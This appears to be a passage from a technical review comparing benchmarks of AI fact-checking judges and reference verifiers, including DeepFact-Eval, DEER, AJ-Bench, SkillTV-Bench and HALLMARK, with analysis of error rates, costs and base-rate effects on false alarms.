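Huang and colleagues' method, Audit-then-Score, lets verifiers challenge a benchmark's labels. A verifier first judges every claim in the benchmark. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its verdict and evidence. An auditor compares this rationale with the one for the current label and changes the label if the new rationale is stronger. The method then scores the verifier against the updated labels.

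The same specialists acted as auditors for three rounds. They didn't know how good each verifier was, and the researchers warned them that both the verifier's answers and their own earlier ones contained mistakes.

| Round | Verifier making the challenges | Experts' accuracy on micro-golds | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
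| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The breakdown of the experts' decisions, whose totals match round 1, suggests that they improved because of the verifier's evidence and not simply because they looked at the claims again. The verifier was right on 40 of the claims that the experts had got wrong, and they adopted its answer on 32 of these. They corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong.

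The experts didn't simply defer to the verifier. They kept their answer on 19 of the 23 claims where they had been right and the verifier was wrong. Their accuracy after the round was 80.4%, higher than the verifier's, which works out to 72.7%.

The whole benchmark has 944 claims and took more than 400 hours of expert time, or at least 25 minutes a claim. At the average pay of about $30 an hour, that is roughly $13 a claim. The first round of labelling took most of the hours. The three audits took about a third of the experts' time on the test set.

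### DeepFact-Eval against its rivals

The researchers then compared verifiers on the 621 test claims, using the final labels. For scoring, they merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". The error rates in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall, which imply that about 61% of the claims are supported. Costs are based on OpenAI's December 2025 prices.

| Verifier | Accuracy | False acceptances | False alarms | Cost per claim |
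|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 87.2% | 20% | 8% | Not given |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 24% | 12% | $1.16 |
| The same, 5 claims at a time | 77.9% | 38% | 12% | $0.30 |
| The same, 10 claims at a time | 76.3% | 44% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, Qwen3-32B | 72.5% | 34% | 23% | Not given |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 78% | 1% | $0.18 |
| FIRE, GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 41% | 42% | Negligible |
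| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 20% | 59% | Negligible |

Huang and colleagues report that, with GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval scores 14.3 points higher than the best general research agent and 24.9 points higher than the best older fact-checker. FIRE and SAFE scored below the roughly 61% that a judge would get by passing every claim. SAFE caught most bad claims but also rejected most good ones, because it tended to call a claim unsupported whenever its search failed.

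GPT-Researcher, an agent built to write reports, made the opposite mistake. It almost never rejected a good claim, but it passed 78% of the bad ones. Even though it could search, it often mistook material on the same topic for support. A larger search budget raised its cost to $0.28 a claim and lowered its accuracy slightly, to 68.3%.

Checking claims in groups of ten reduces the tokens the judge reads per claim by 82% and lowers accuracy by 7 points. The judge reads about 517,000 tokens to check one claim on its own and about 935,000 to check ten together. Nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from false acceptances, which rise from 24% to 44%, possibly because the judge does less research on each claim.

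At $1.16 a claim, checking a report with 200 claims would cost $232. Checking the claims in groups of ten would cost $42. Few developers would pay either price for every report, though $1.16 each might be reasonable for a few important claims.

### Do the revised labels favour the verifier?

DeepFact-Eval made the challenges in the last two audit rounds and was then scored against labels they had helped to change. This gives it an advantage over rivals that never made a challenge. When DeepFact-Eval correctly disagreed with a label, it had a chance to get the label corrected, while GPT-Researcher had no such chance and lost the point if the label stayed wrong. If DeepFact-Eval made the same mistake as a label, it would not challenge that label.

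The researchers' Audit-then-Score method calls for auditing each rival before scoring it, but they skipped the audits because no rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the micro-golds.

The effect could be large. In round 3, 182 of the 621 claims needed expert work. If these were all disagreements between the verifier and the labels, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 matched only 71% of the labels before the experts reviewed them. It scores 87.2% on the final labels. Some of that rise comes from merging two of the three verdicts, and much of it probably reflects better labels. But the published figures don't separate real corrections from changes that only moved the labels toward the verifier's verdicts.

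The micro-golds are the best evidence that most of the corrections were right, because the researchers set those answers in advance. In round 1, the experts changed 32 wrong answers to right ones and 4 right answers to wrong ones. But the micro-golds were designed to be clear-cut. When the literature on a claim is mixed, a fluent rationale may persuade an auditor who would otherwise have reached a different and equally reasonable verdict.

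I think DeepFact-Eval is probably the best of the verifiers tested, since it also led on the micro-golds, but I would not rely on the exact size of its lead. A fairer test would let the other verifiers make challenges too, or have new experts check a random sample of claims, including those that no verifier disputed. The researchers asked their experts to repeat the work a month later, and 92.7% of the verdicts stayed the same, but these were the same experts and they could see all the verifiers' rationales.

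The problem could grow as the benchmark changes. Huang and colleagues plan to use mainly models as auditors and to bring in experts once changes exceed 5% of the verdicts. They also plan to keep monitoring the micro-golds and to publish each version of the labels, so that others can compare verifiers on the same version.

A similar bias affects their tests on older benchmarks. On SciFact, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels. The researchers then reviewed only the disagreements, so its estimated accuracy could only go up, and it rose to 94.7%. Any claims that the verifier and the label both got wrong still count as correct.

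Some of those old labels are clearly bad, though. For example, SciFact labels as supported the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind it found no convincing link between common variants of the gene and breast cancer, but the claim covers the whole gene, including a rare mutation that geneticists associate with higher risk.

### DEER: checking uncited claims without searching the web

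*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of expert reports, checks uncited claims more cheaply by looking for their sources elsewhere in the same report.

Suppose a report cites source [3] for a city's population in 2010 and source [4] for its population in 2020. Two paragraphs later it says, without a citation, that the city grew by a fifth. A model identifies the earlier sentences that this one depends on, and the judge checks it against both sources. If $C(s_i)$ is the set of sources cited in sentence $s_i$, and $R(s_i)$ is the set of earlier sentences it depends on, then the judge uses:

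$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k)$$

Tracing the meaning should produce fewer false pairs than Onweller and colleagues' parser, which relied on position, as long as the model finds the right sentences.

Extracting the claims is the less reliable stage. GPT-5-mini found about 92% of them when it worked in batches of ten, while GPT-5 cost almost six times as much and found slightly fewer. But GPT-5-mini had an F1 of only 69% when sorting claims into six types. The type determines whether the judge checks a claim against its sources, so a misclassified claim may go unchecked.

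The checking itself went better:

| How GPT-5-mini checked claims | F1 | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 87.3 | $12.84 |
| 10 at a time | 90.9 | $3.65 |
| 20 at a time | 91.6 | $3.46 |
| 20 at a time, with a retrieval step | 87.3 | $0.95 |

Grouping claims made DEER's judge cheaper and more accurate, whereas it made DeepFact-Eval worse. DEER's sources are already determined, so a larger group doesn't reduce the searching for each claim. The retrieval step, which presumably passes on only selected parts of a source, saved more money but cancelled the gain in accuracy.

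A full DEER evaluation of a report, including a separate rubric-based assessment by GPT-5.2, costs about $0.50 to $1.00, which is less than DeepFact-Eval costs for one claim. However, the two F1 scores aren't comparable because the judges check different things. DEER opens only the report's own sources, so it would pass the ADHD claim if the report cited the 2011 study. It also skips claims with no identifiable source anywhere in the report, which may be the ones that most need checking.

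### The same model with and without tools

DeepFact-Eval differs from competing judges in both its instructions and its tools, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of tools. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with and without tools on 516 agent trajectories covering web research, files and databases, and office software. With tools, average F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

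The averages overstate the benefit for research reports. They weight seven groups of tasks equally, and three involve office software, where a judge often has to open the finished slide or spreadsheet to see whether the agent succeeded. GPT-5-mini gained an average of 24 points on those three groups and 5 on the other four.

The two groups of web-research tasks are the most similar to checking a report. "Wide" tasks collect many facts into a table, and "deep" tasks need several linked searches. In a typical check, an agent claimed that the film *The Beekeeper* opened in the United States and China on the same day. The judge opened three of the pages the agent cited, found the date for each country and passed the claim. The table gives the error rates first without tools, then with them.

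| Judge and tasks | F1 | False acceptances | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, wide | 60.8 → 65.9 | 40% → 18% | 37% → 41% | 0.62 → 0.71 |
| GPT-5-mini, deep | 68.4 → 75.7 | 39% → 37% | 38% → 28% | 0.62 → 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, wide | 63.7 → 72.5 | 44% → 41% | 30% → 17% | 0.63 → 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, deep | 62.9 → 82.1 | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% | 0.65 → 0.73 |

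Balanced accuracy rose by 6 to 9 points in every row. DeepSeek's 19-point F1 gain on deep tasks is misleading because tools also made it more lenient. It passed 36% of bad answers with tools, up from 21% without them. About two thirds of the answers on deep tasks are good, so a judge that passed every answer would get an F1 of about 80. DeepSeek without tools was better on these tasks for a developer who mainly wants to catch bad evidence.

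A stronger model can also make up for the lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 overall without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini scored with them. On the web-research tasks, it came within a point of DeepSeek with tools.

In some settings, tools lowered the score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on tasks involving files, though it rose on wide searches. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 60.8 to 51.1 on wide searches when Shi and colleagues ran it in ReAct, a framework that has the model write out its reasoning before every action. The software that connects a model to its tools can therefore matter as much as the tools. Allowing more rounds of tool use helped, mostly when the limit had been very low.

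Most of the remaining errors happened after the judge had looked something up, so better search would do little to prevent them. Of DeepSeek's mistakes on deep searches, about 54% came from reasoning wrongly from correct evidence, about 40% from misreading what a tool returned, and only about 6% from failing to use a tool or using the wrong one.

*SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no overall benefit from tools alone. Judges were given an agent's trajectory, its output files and the written instructions ("skills") it had worked from, and had to decide whether it had completed its task. The agent had failed in 156 of the 203 cases.

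| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Failures passed (of 156) | Successes rejected (of 47) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 124 (79%) | 4 (9%) | 0.56 |
| With tools | 105 (67%) | 9 (19%) | 0.57 |
| With tools and a refined checking procedure | 71 (46%) | 13 (28%) | 0.63 |

Tools made the judge stricter but hardly improved its ability to tell success from failure. The larger gain came from giving the judge written instructions to plan its checks, carry them out, record what it found and only then decide. The researchers had a model revise these instructions several times, using cases the judge had got wrong.

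That gain may be overstated. The paper says the cases used for revision and evaluation share no tasks. But it also says the 36 cases used to choose between versions cover "all 14 task families", and the evaluation set also has 14 tasks. If those 36 cases came from the evaluation set, the researchers chose the procedure partly by its results on the data used to test it. Even with the procedure, the judge passed nearly half of the failures.

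Neither AJ-Bench nor SkillTV-Bench reports what the tools cost per verdict. Shi and colleagues limited their main comparison to two inexpensive models for budget reasons, and they tested four more on only part of the benchmark because judging with tools cost much more.

The survey by You and colleagues also reports uneven gains in a comparison of five judges on three benchmarks. It defines agentic judges more broadly, to include groups of models that review one another's reasoning. The benchmarks mainly test whether a judge picks the answer people prefer, so they provide little information about how well judges check evidence.

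## HALLMARK: checking that references exist, and the cost of false alarms

Checking a reference list is a narrower task than checking a claim. The verifier takes a bibliographic record (authors, title, venue and year) and checks whether the work exists and the details are right. It doesn't check whether the work supports the claim it is cited for, so a real article with correct details would pass even if it were irrelevant.

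In January 2026, the company GPTZero reported finding at least 100 fabricated citations in a scan of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). The fabricated citations appeared in at least 53 papers according to Fortune (2026), and in 51 according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Some citations were entirely invented, and others combined details from several real papers.

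Conferences now reject papers for citing work that doesn't exist. ACL, a conference on language processing, did this and then found the same fault in more than 100 papers it had accepted. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, and if nobody checks it, the paper could be wrongly rejected.

### What the test contains

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that check whether references exist. Its benchmark has 2,526 references, 1,036 good and 1,490 bad. Most of the good ones are records of papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the bad ones by altering real records or having a language model invent papers, and took 108 from real incidents.

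The bad references cover 14 types of error. Some are obvious, such as a paper by "John Doe and Jane Smith" or one dated 2030. Others require exact knowledge to catch, such as a real title with another paper's authors, or "Attention Is All You Want" in place of "Attention Is All You Need". GPT-5.1 caught every placeholder author but only 45% of the swapped author lists.

In the main test, 12 language models judged 606 bad and 513 good references without looking anything up. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the good ones. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the good ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught slightly more (91.1%) but wrongly flagged 70.2% of the good references.

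### How many flags are correct

More than half of the references in this test are bad, a much higher share than a conference would normally see. If a conference checked 1,000 references and 2% were bad, Claude Opus 4.7 would catch about 18 of the 20 bad ones but also flag about 151 of the 980 good ones. Only about 18 of its 169 flags, or 11%, would be correct.

If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the share of references that are bad, then:

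$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If 20% of the references were bad, Opus would correctly flag 181 and wrongly flag 123. With the same verifier, 60% of flags would then be correct, so a flag would deserve much more trust.

| Verifier | Bad references caught | False alarms | Correct flags if 2% are bad | Correct flags if 20% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% | 70.4% |
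| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% | 59.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 6.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4.0% | 33.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 24.5% |

The verifiers rank in the same order in the last two columns because their order depends only on the ratio *d*/*f*. This ratio is 9.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.9 for Opus and 1.3 for DeepSeek. When 2% of references are bad, the ratio has to reach 49 for half the flags to be correct. A verifier that catches 90% of bad references would need a false alarm rate below 2%, and none of the verifiers tested managed that.

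A high ratio isn't enough by itself, since Gemini 2.5 Pro gets its ratio by letting more than half of the bad references through. Kim and colleagues recommend prioritizing fewer false alarms when reviewers' time is short, and better detection when a missed fabrication would do much more harm than an extra check.

The 2% figure is a guess, and it may be too high for a conference. If each of the 4,841 NeurIPS papers had 50 references, GPTZero's 100 confirmed fabrications would be about 0.04% of all references. At that rate, only about one in 400 of Opus's flags would be correct. The true rate is probably higher than 0.04%, because GPTZero counted only the fabrications it could confirm, and HALLMARK also counts references that get the details of real papers wrong.

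Text written by a language model can have a much higher rate of invented citations. When researchers had ChatGPT write short literature reviews in 2023, 18% of GPT-4's citations and 55% of GPT-3.5's were invented. Current research agents search for their sources and probably invent fewer, since nearly all the links from proprietary models opened in Onweller and colleagues' test.

The error rates also change over time. Kim and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 in May and again in September 2026 with the same prompt and settings. Its detection rate rose from 75.2% to 90.6%, and its false alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. With the May figures, 17.6% of its flags would be correct at a 2% base rate, a higher share than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues attribute the change to the service behind the model's name, so a developer can't assume that measurements from a few months earlier still hold.

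### Why looking things up can make matters worse

Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search databases of scholarly papers, including CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv, up to five times per reference. The share of bad references it caught rose by 13 percentage points, but the share of good references it wrongly flagged rose by 7. If 2% of references are bad, only 4.0% of its flags would be correct, the same as without search.

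The false alarms occurred because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, even though no database holds every paper. To test this explanation without a language model, the researchers searched three databases for the title of every reference and applied three simple rules to the results.

| Flag the reference if | Bad references caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
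| Any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| At least two have no match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three have no match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The false alarm column also shows how incomplete the databases are. A real paper missing from two databases counts in the first two rows, and one missing from all three counts in every row. The three rates therefore add up to 0.98, the average number of databases, out of three, that missed each real paper. This means that a database missed about a third of the real papers on average.

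Flagging a reference only when all three searches fail removes most false alarms, but it misses every bad reference with a real title, such as one that lists the wrong authors. A better checker also has to compare the record it finds with the reference and flag any contradiction.

Failed database requests can cause false alarms, just as gaps in a database can. A verifier that treats a failed request as "no such paper" will flag real papers. One database, Semantic Scholar, rejected the researchers' requests during this comparison.

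Lookups did much less harm when the real papers were easy to find. Kim and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 a program that searches several databases and tested it on the ChatGPT citations from 2023. The false alarm rate was 4.5%, compared with 47.0% on the machine-learning papers with the same program. The real works in the ChatGPT set are all journal articles, which the databases cover well.

### Papers newer than the model

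Without lookups, a model has to rely on what it learned in training. A real paper published after the model's training data ends looks much like an invented one, because it has seen neither.

GPT-5.1's false alarm rate was 75.9% on real papers from 2024 and 2025, up from 41.1%. Its training data ends in September 2024, and it flagged 99.3% of the 2025 papers. GPT-5.4, whose training data runs to August 2025, flagged 56.8% of them. GPT-5.1 flagged 56.2% of the 2024 papers and GPT-5.4 flagged 28.0%. More recent training data helps, but GPT-5.4 still raised false alarms on papers old enough for it to have seen.

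Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same false alarm rates on the newer papers as on the older ones. The models may have seen more of the newer papers in training. To check, the researchers gave each model a paper's title and year and asked for its authors. Opus accepted 84% of the real papers whose authors it couldn't name, so it doesn't treat every unfamiliar paper as fake.

This tolerance disappeared when the date itself looked wrong. Opus flagged 94.8% of real biomedical papers from 2026, and the ten other models tested flagged at least as many. In 89% of these false alarms, the model gave the date as a reason, for example that 2026 was in the future. The prompt includes a check on whether the year makes sense but doesn't include today's date. A developer should probably supply the date before using such a verifier on a research agent's report, which may cite work from the past month.

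HALLMARK also tested telling models to answer "uncertain" if a paper might be newer than their training data. GPT-5.1 then answered "uncertain" for 94% of the new papers, but also for 53% of the old ones. Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, giving that answer for 49% of the new papers and 9% of the old ones. Someone still has to check the references that the model marks "uncertain".

### A rule-based checker followed by a language model

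The best result came from a cascade, in which a cheap check handles the easy cases and a language model handles the rest. The first stage is bibtex-updater, a program that searches several databases and compares each field of the reference with the closest record. It uses no language model and costs a fraction of a cent per reference. By itself, it caught 82.0% of the bad references with 5.1% false alarms.

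In the cascade, the program settled 882 of the 1,119 references and sent the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five tool calls on each. Sonnet labeled 151 of them bad and two good, and left 84 undecided. If the undecided ones are counted as bad, the cascade caught 99.0% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the good ones. If only 2% of references were bad, 35% of its flags would be correct.

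These counts suggest that Sonnet contributed very little to the score. If the program had flagged all 237 uncertain references, only two verdicts would have changed. Detection would have been at least 99.0%, and false alarms at most 4.1%. Flagging them all works here because so many references in the test are bad. At most 21 of the 237 can have been good. At a real conference, most of the uncertain references would be good, and the result would depend on how well the model recognized them as good.

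In a test on biomedical papers, the program couldn't reach a verdict on 71% of the 152 good references, partly because its rules suit machine-learning papers. With Sonnet as the second stage, the cascade reached a verdict on all of them. It caught 97.5% of the bad references, but it also wrongly flagged 18.9% of the good ones, about the same rate as a good model working alone in the main test. If 2% of references were bad, only about 10% of its flags would be correct.

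Kim and colleagues call the cascade's main result an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. The benchmark's error types partly match the program's checks, so the program may do worse on errors they didn't anticipate. But it doesn't just reproduce their labels. When they audited the benchmark, they found 52 real papers labelled as bad, and the program had passed 40 of them.

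Results also depend on how the work is divided between the program and the model. When the researchers instead put the program's findings into GPT-5.1's prompt and used the model's verdict, the detection rate was 84.3% and the false alarm rate was 14.4%. The model often dismissed mismatches the program had found. For example, it caught 48% of the swapped author lists, while the program alone caught 98.5%.

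### Smaller models

Small models did badly at this task, although cheap judges had competed well with expensive ones at checking whether sources support claims in Leung and colleagues' study. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86.6% of the bad references but also flagged 44.4% of the good ones. Four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, flagged more than 95% of all references. Their answers almost never expressed doubt, and the larger models were no better than the smallest.

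A likely explanation is that a model judging support is given the source and mainly needs to read it well, whereas a model checking a reference without lookups has to remember the literature. A small model can store less of it.

Rewording the prompt doesn't seem to substitute for a better model. Across four prompts and four models, the wording moved a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 points but barely changed the models' ranking. HALLMARK also used an automatic method to improve the prompt, but the small models still had high false alarm rates.

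DeepSeek-V3.2 costs less than Opus 4.7, at about $0.25 versus $5.00 per 1,000 references, but it leaves a reviewer with more flags to check. At a 2% base rate, DeepSeek would raise about 706 flags, compared with 169 for Opus.

### What counts as a fabricated reference

The ranking also depends on which errors should be flagged. HALLMARK counts a reference as bad if it gives the wrong conference for a real paper, though many people wouldn't call that fabricated. It also counts some references whose titles differ from the real ones only by a hyphen or British spelling, a mistake a careful author could easily make.

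Kim and colleagues rescored the verifiers, counting four types of error as good references. In all four, the cited work is real but its details are wrong. Flagging one of these references therefore counted as a false alarm. Under this scoring, bibtex-updater alone ranked above the cascade.

A narrow definition helps the program because it often misses such errors. For example, it caught only 45% of wrong venues and 22% of incomplete author lists. The errors it missed can count as correct decisions once the definition is narrowed. The cascade catches more of these errors, so more of its correct decisions can become wrong under the narrow definition.

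Conferences haven't agreed on what counts as a hallucinated reference. A venue that rejects papers for invented sources might prefer a narrow definition, while an author tidying a bibliography would want to know about every wrong detail. The benchmark labels each bad reference with its type of error, so both can rescore the verifiers on the errors they care about.

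## Why judges miss bad evidence: the explanations compared

The same judge can score poorly on one test and very well on another. GPT-OSS-120B scored 46.5% on REFLECT's report errors, an F1 of 0.649 on Leung and colleagues' test of whether sources supported claims, and 88.9 out of 100 on RuVerBench's reports. Much of the difference comes from each test's task and scoring method.

### The three scores on one scale

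| | REFLECT, reports | Citation verifier study, support | RuVerBench, reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge saw | A whole report, possibly without its sources | One claim and the text of the page it cites | The user's question, a whole report and one criterion |
| Question to the judge | How good is this report? | Does this page support this claim? | Does this report meet this criterion? |
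| Origin of the errors | Planted, one per report, small and plausible | Mostly planted, often contradicting the source | Natural |
| Score | Share of pairs in which the sound version got the higher score | F1 for good citations | Balanced accuracy |
| Ties | Count as failures | Can't occur | Can't occur |
| Good items | One in each pair | 18% | 39% |
| Score for treating every item as good | 0% | 0.31 | 50 |
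| Best score | 47.5% | 0.750 | 94.7 |

Two judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took all three tests, so we can put their results on one scale. Suppose a judge passes a share *a* of good items and rejects a share *b* of bad ones, and we give it a pair with one of each. Under REFLECT's rule, it succeeds only if it passes the good item and rejects the bad one, because two equal verdicts are a tie. Depending on how its errors overlap, its success rate lies between these limits:

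$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{success rate} \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

| Judge | REFLECT, reports | Citation study, converted | RuVerBench, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5% | 51–53% | 78–89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 53–55% | 89–95% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the first two tests now nearly agree. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on them still differ by about 20 points, though frequent ties on REFLECT could explain this. The larger gap is between both tests and RuVerBench, where the criterion contains the right answer and the judge doesn't need a source. The conversion changes only the scoring, so some of that gap may be because RuVerBench's items are easier.

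The two lower scores also reflect opposite failures, so an explanation that accounts for one may not account for the other. On REFLECT, judges failed to mark down a damaged report. In the citation study, these two judges rarely accepted a bad citation but often rejected good ones. Leung and colleagues therefore recommend working on judges' strictness before their ability to detect fabrication.

### People disagree about what counts as support

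Some apparent errors may be reasonable readings of an unclear question. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's verdicts on support with human ones. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, runs yearly evaluations of search systems. In the 2024 evaluation, 45 submissions answered questions from Bing's search logs and cited a passage for each sentence. A person and GPT-4o each judged whether the first passage cited gave the sentence full, partial or no support.

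On 22 topics, people worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The published totals are enough to reconstruct how the two sets of labels compare, as percentages of 6,742 sentences:

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Person: partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| Person: none | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 |

They agreed on 56% of sentences (kappa of about 0.33) and gave opposite labels, full and none, on only 7.4%. More than four fifths of the disagreements involved a partial label. Merging partial with none raises agreement to 74% and kappa to 0.47, so the middle category accounts for only some of the disagreement.

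GPT-4o gave the higher label on 31% of sentences, and the human assessor did on 13%. GPT-4o could have been too lenient, or the assessors too strict. To find out, Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disputed sentences from scratch. Among those from the 22 topics, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% and with the original assessor on 31%. The original assessors had sometimes overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage.

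This result depends on one person's readings, and it doesn't show that GPT-4o was usually right. In the disputed sample, the original assessors gave "none" most often (47%), GPT-4o gave "partial" about half the time, and the new judge gave "full" half the time. Llama 3.1 405B also tended to give "partial" and agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the original assessors. Both models may tend to choose the middle label when uncertain.

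On the other 14 topics, people saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement was higher, at 72%. Because the topics were different, the increase doesn't measure how much the label influenced people's choices. The disagreements mattered less when the labels were used to rank systems. The rankings from human and GPT-4o labels had a correlation above 0.79 (Kendall's tau).

Even a yes-or-no question leaves room for ambiguity. Leung and colleagues told the six models on their labelling council to answer 1 or 0, but in 29% of the decisions on which the models disagreed, at least one gave 0.5. The researchers count 0.5 as a pass, so a judge that rates a claim as half supported is counted as accepting the citation.

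Agreement is better when the procedure breaks the question into narrow checks. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied research systems in which several agents pass information to one another. For each sentence an agent wrote, a GPT-5-mini judge worked through these steps:

1. It copied out every passage in the agent's input that might support the sentence, then checked whether the passages together did so. If not, it labelled the sentence a hallucination.
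2. It removed the passages that had no citation and checked again. If support was now missing, the agent had relied on uncited material.
3. It compared the sentence's citations with those of the supporting passages. The agent might have cited nothing, or left out a source that the sentence needed.

Two people independently labelled each of 50 sentences, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed with a kappa of 0.71. The automated procedure matched the final label on 76% of sentences (95% interval 63% to 86%), with a kappa of 0.62.

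The kappa of 0.62 is much better than the 0.33 from TREC, but narrow questions may not be the cause. GPT-5-mini is newer than GPT-4o, and the labels and texts also differ. Hirsch and colleagues don't report how the same model did with one broad question. The judge is also probably further behind people than the gap between 0.62 and 0.71 suggests. The 0.71 measures how well two annotators agreed with each other, and each probably agreed better with the final label, which came out of their work.

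These comparisons show that ambiguity exists, but not how much of a judge's error it causes. A clearer test would be to tighten the definition of support until people agreed almost perfectly. If judges still disagreed with people as often as before, ambiguity would not be the main cause of their errors.

### The source is missing

Some failures, such as unnoticed swaps of citation numbers, must happen because the judge doesn't have the source. It's unclear how many, and *Time to REFLECT* doesn't compare judges with and without the cited pages.

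In AJ-Bench, the closest controlled experiment, tools helped judges of web research only modestly. Having the evidence was often not enough.

Peng and colleagues avoided this problem in RuVerBench by removing about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable. Their judges almost always had what they needed to assess the remaining criteria, which may be one reason for the high scores.

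Researchers could test the explanation directly by having one judge score the same reports twice, the second time with the text of every cited page. REFLECT has 26 report pairs with a wrong citation, enough to detect a large effect. If the judge did no better on these pairs when given the pages, the lack of source text would not explain why it missed the wrong citations.

### A small error is lost in a long text

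*Time to REFLECT* suggests that judges miss local errors because each error has little effect on a score for the whole output. Judges did perform much better on single steps and passages, but part of that gain may come from knowing where to look and giving fewer ties, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

Most judges also scored lower on RuVerBench's long coding trajectories than on its reports, but the tasks differ in more than length. Even at the same length, checking whether an agent followed its project's rules at every step would be harder than finding a fact in a report.

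Length can't explain every failure. The TREC passages were only 500 to 1,000 characters long, yet Thakur and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o ignored the end of the sentence it was checking and labelled the whole sentence as supported. They also tried giving GPT-4o several passages at once and had the impression that one at a time worked better, but give no figures.

A clean test of this explanation would keep the damaged passage and the question fixed while adding increasing amounts of undamaged text around the passage. It should also ask the judge to point to the error, because a judge that notices the error may still give tied scores. REFLECT records where each edit is, so its data would suit this test. If judges found the error as often in 5,000 words as in 200, the explanation would fail.

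### The judge trusts its own knowledge over the source

This explanation has the best experimental support. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then swapped the reference for a wrong answer. For example, when the original answer to a question about goalkeepers was Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible swap replaced him with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random swap with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer.

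The judge's task stays trivial after the swap. If the reference now names Lehmann, the judge should mark a candidate answer of Lehmann correct and Buffon incorrect. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap on SciQ, the science question set on which most judges did worst.

| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
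| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% → 35.1% | 84.7% → 69.1% |

Three further results suggest that the judge's own knowledge is the cause. Accuracy hardly changed when Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer to a question as the new reference. Swapping in a famous person lowered accuracy more than swapping in an obscure one. Judges also followed the reference more closely on facts that change quickly, where their own knowledge is probably weaker.

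Most of the lost accuracy came from rejecting candidates that matched the swapped reference. In a citation check, this would mean rejecting a claim that matches its source because the judge rates both as wrong. Some judges must also have made the opposite error, which would mean accepting a claim because it sounds true, even though its source contradicts it. Half of the candidates should fail, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 36.2%, which is possible only if it passed at least 27.6% of the candidates that contradicted the reference.

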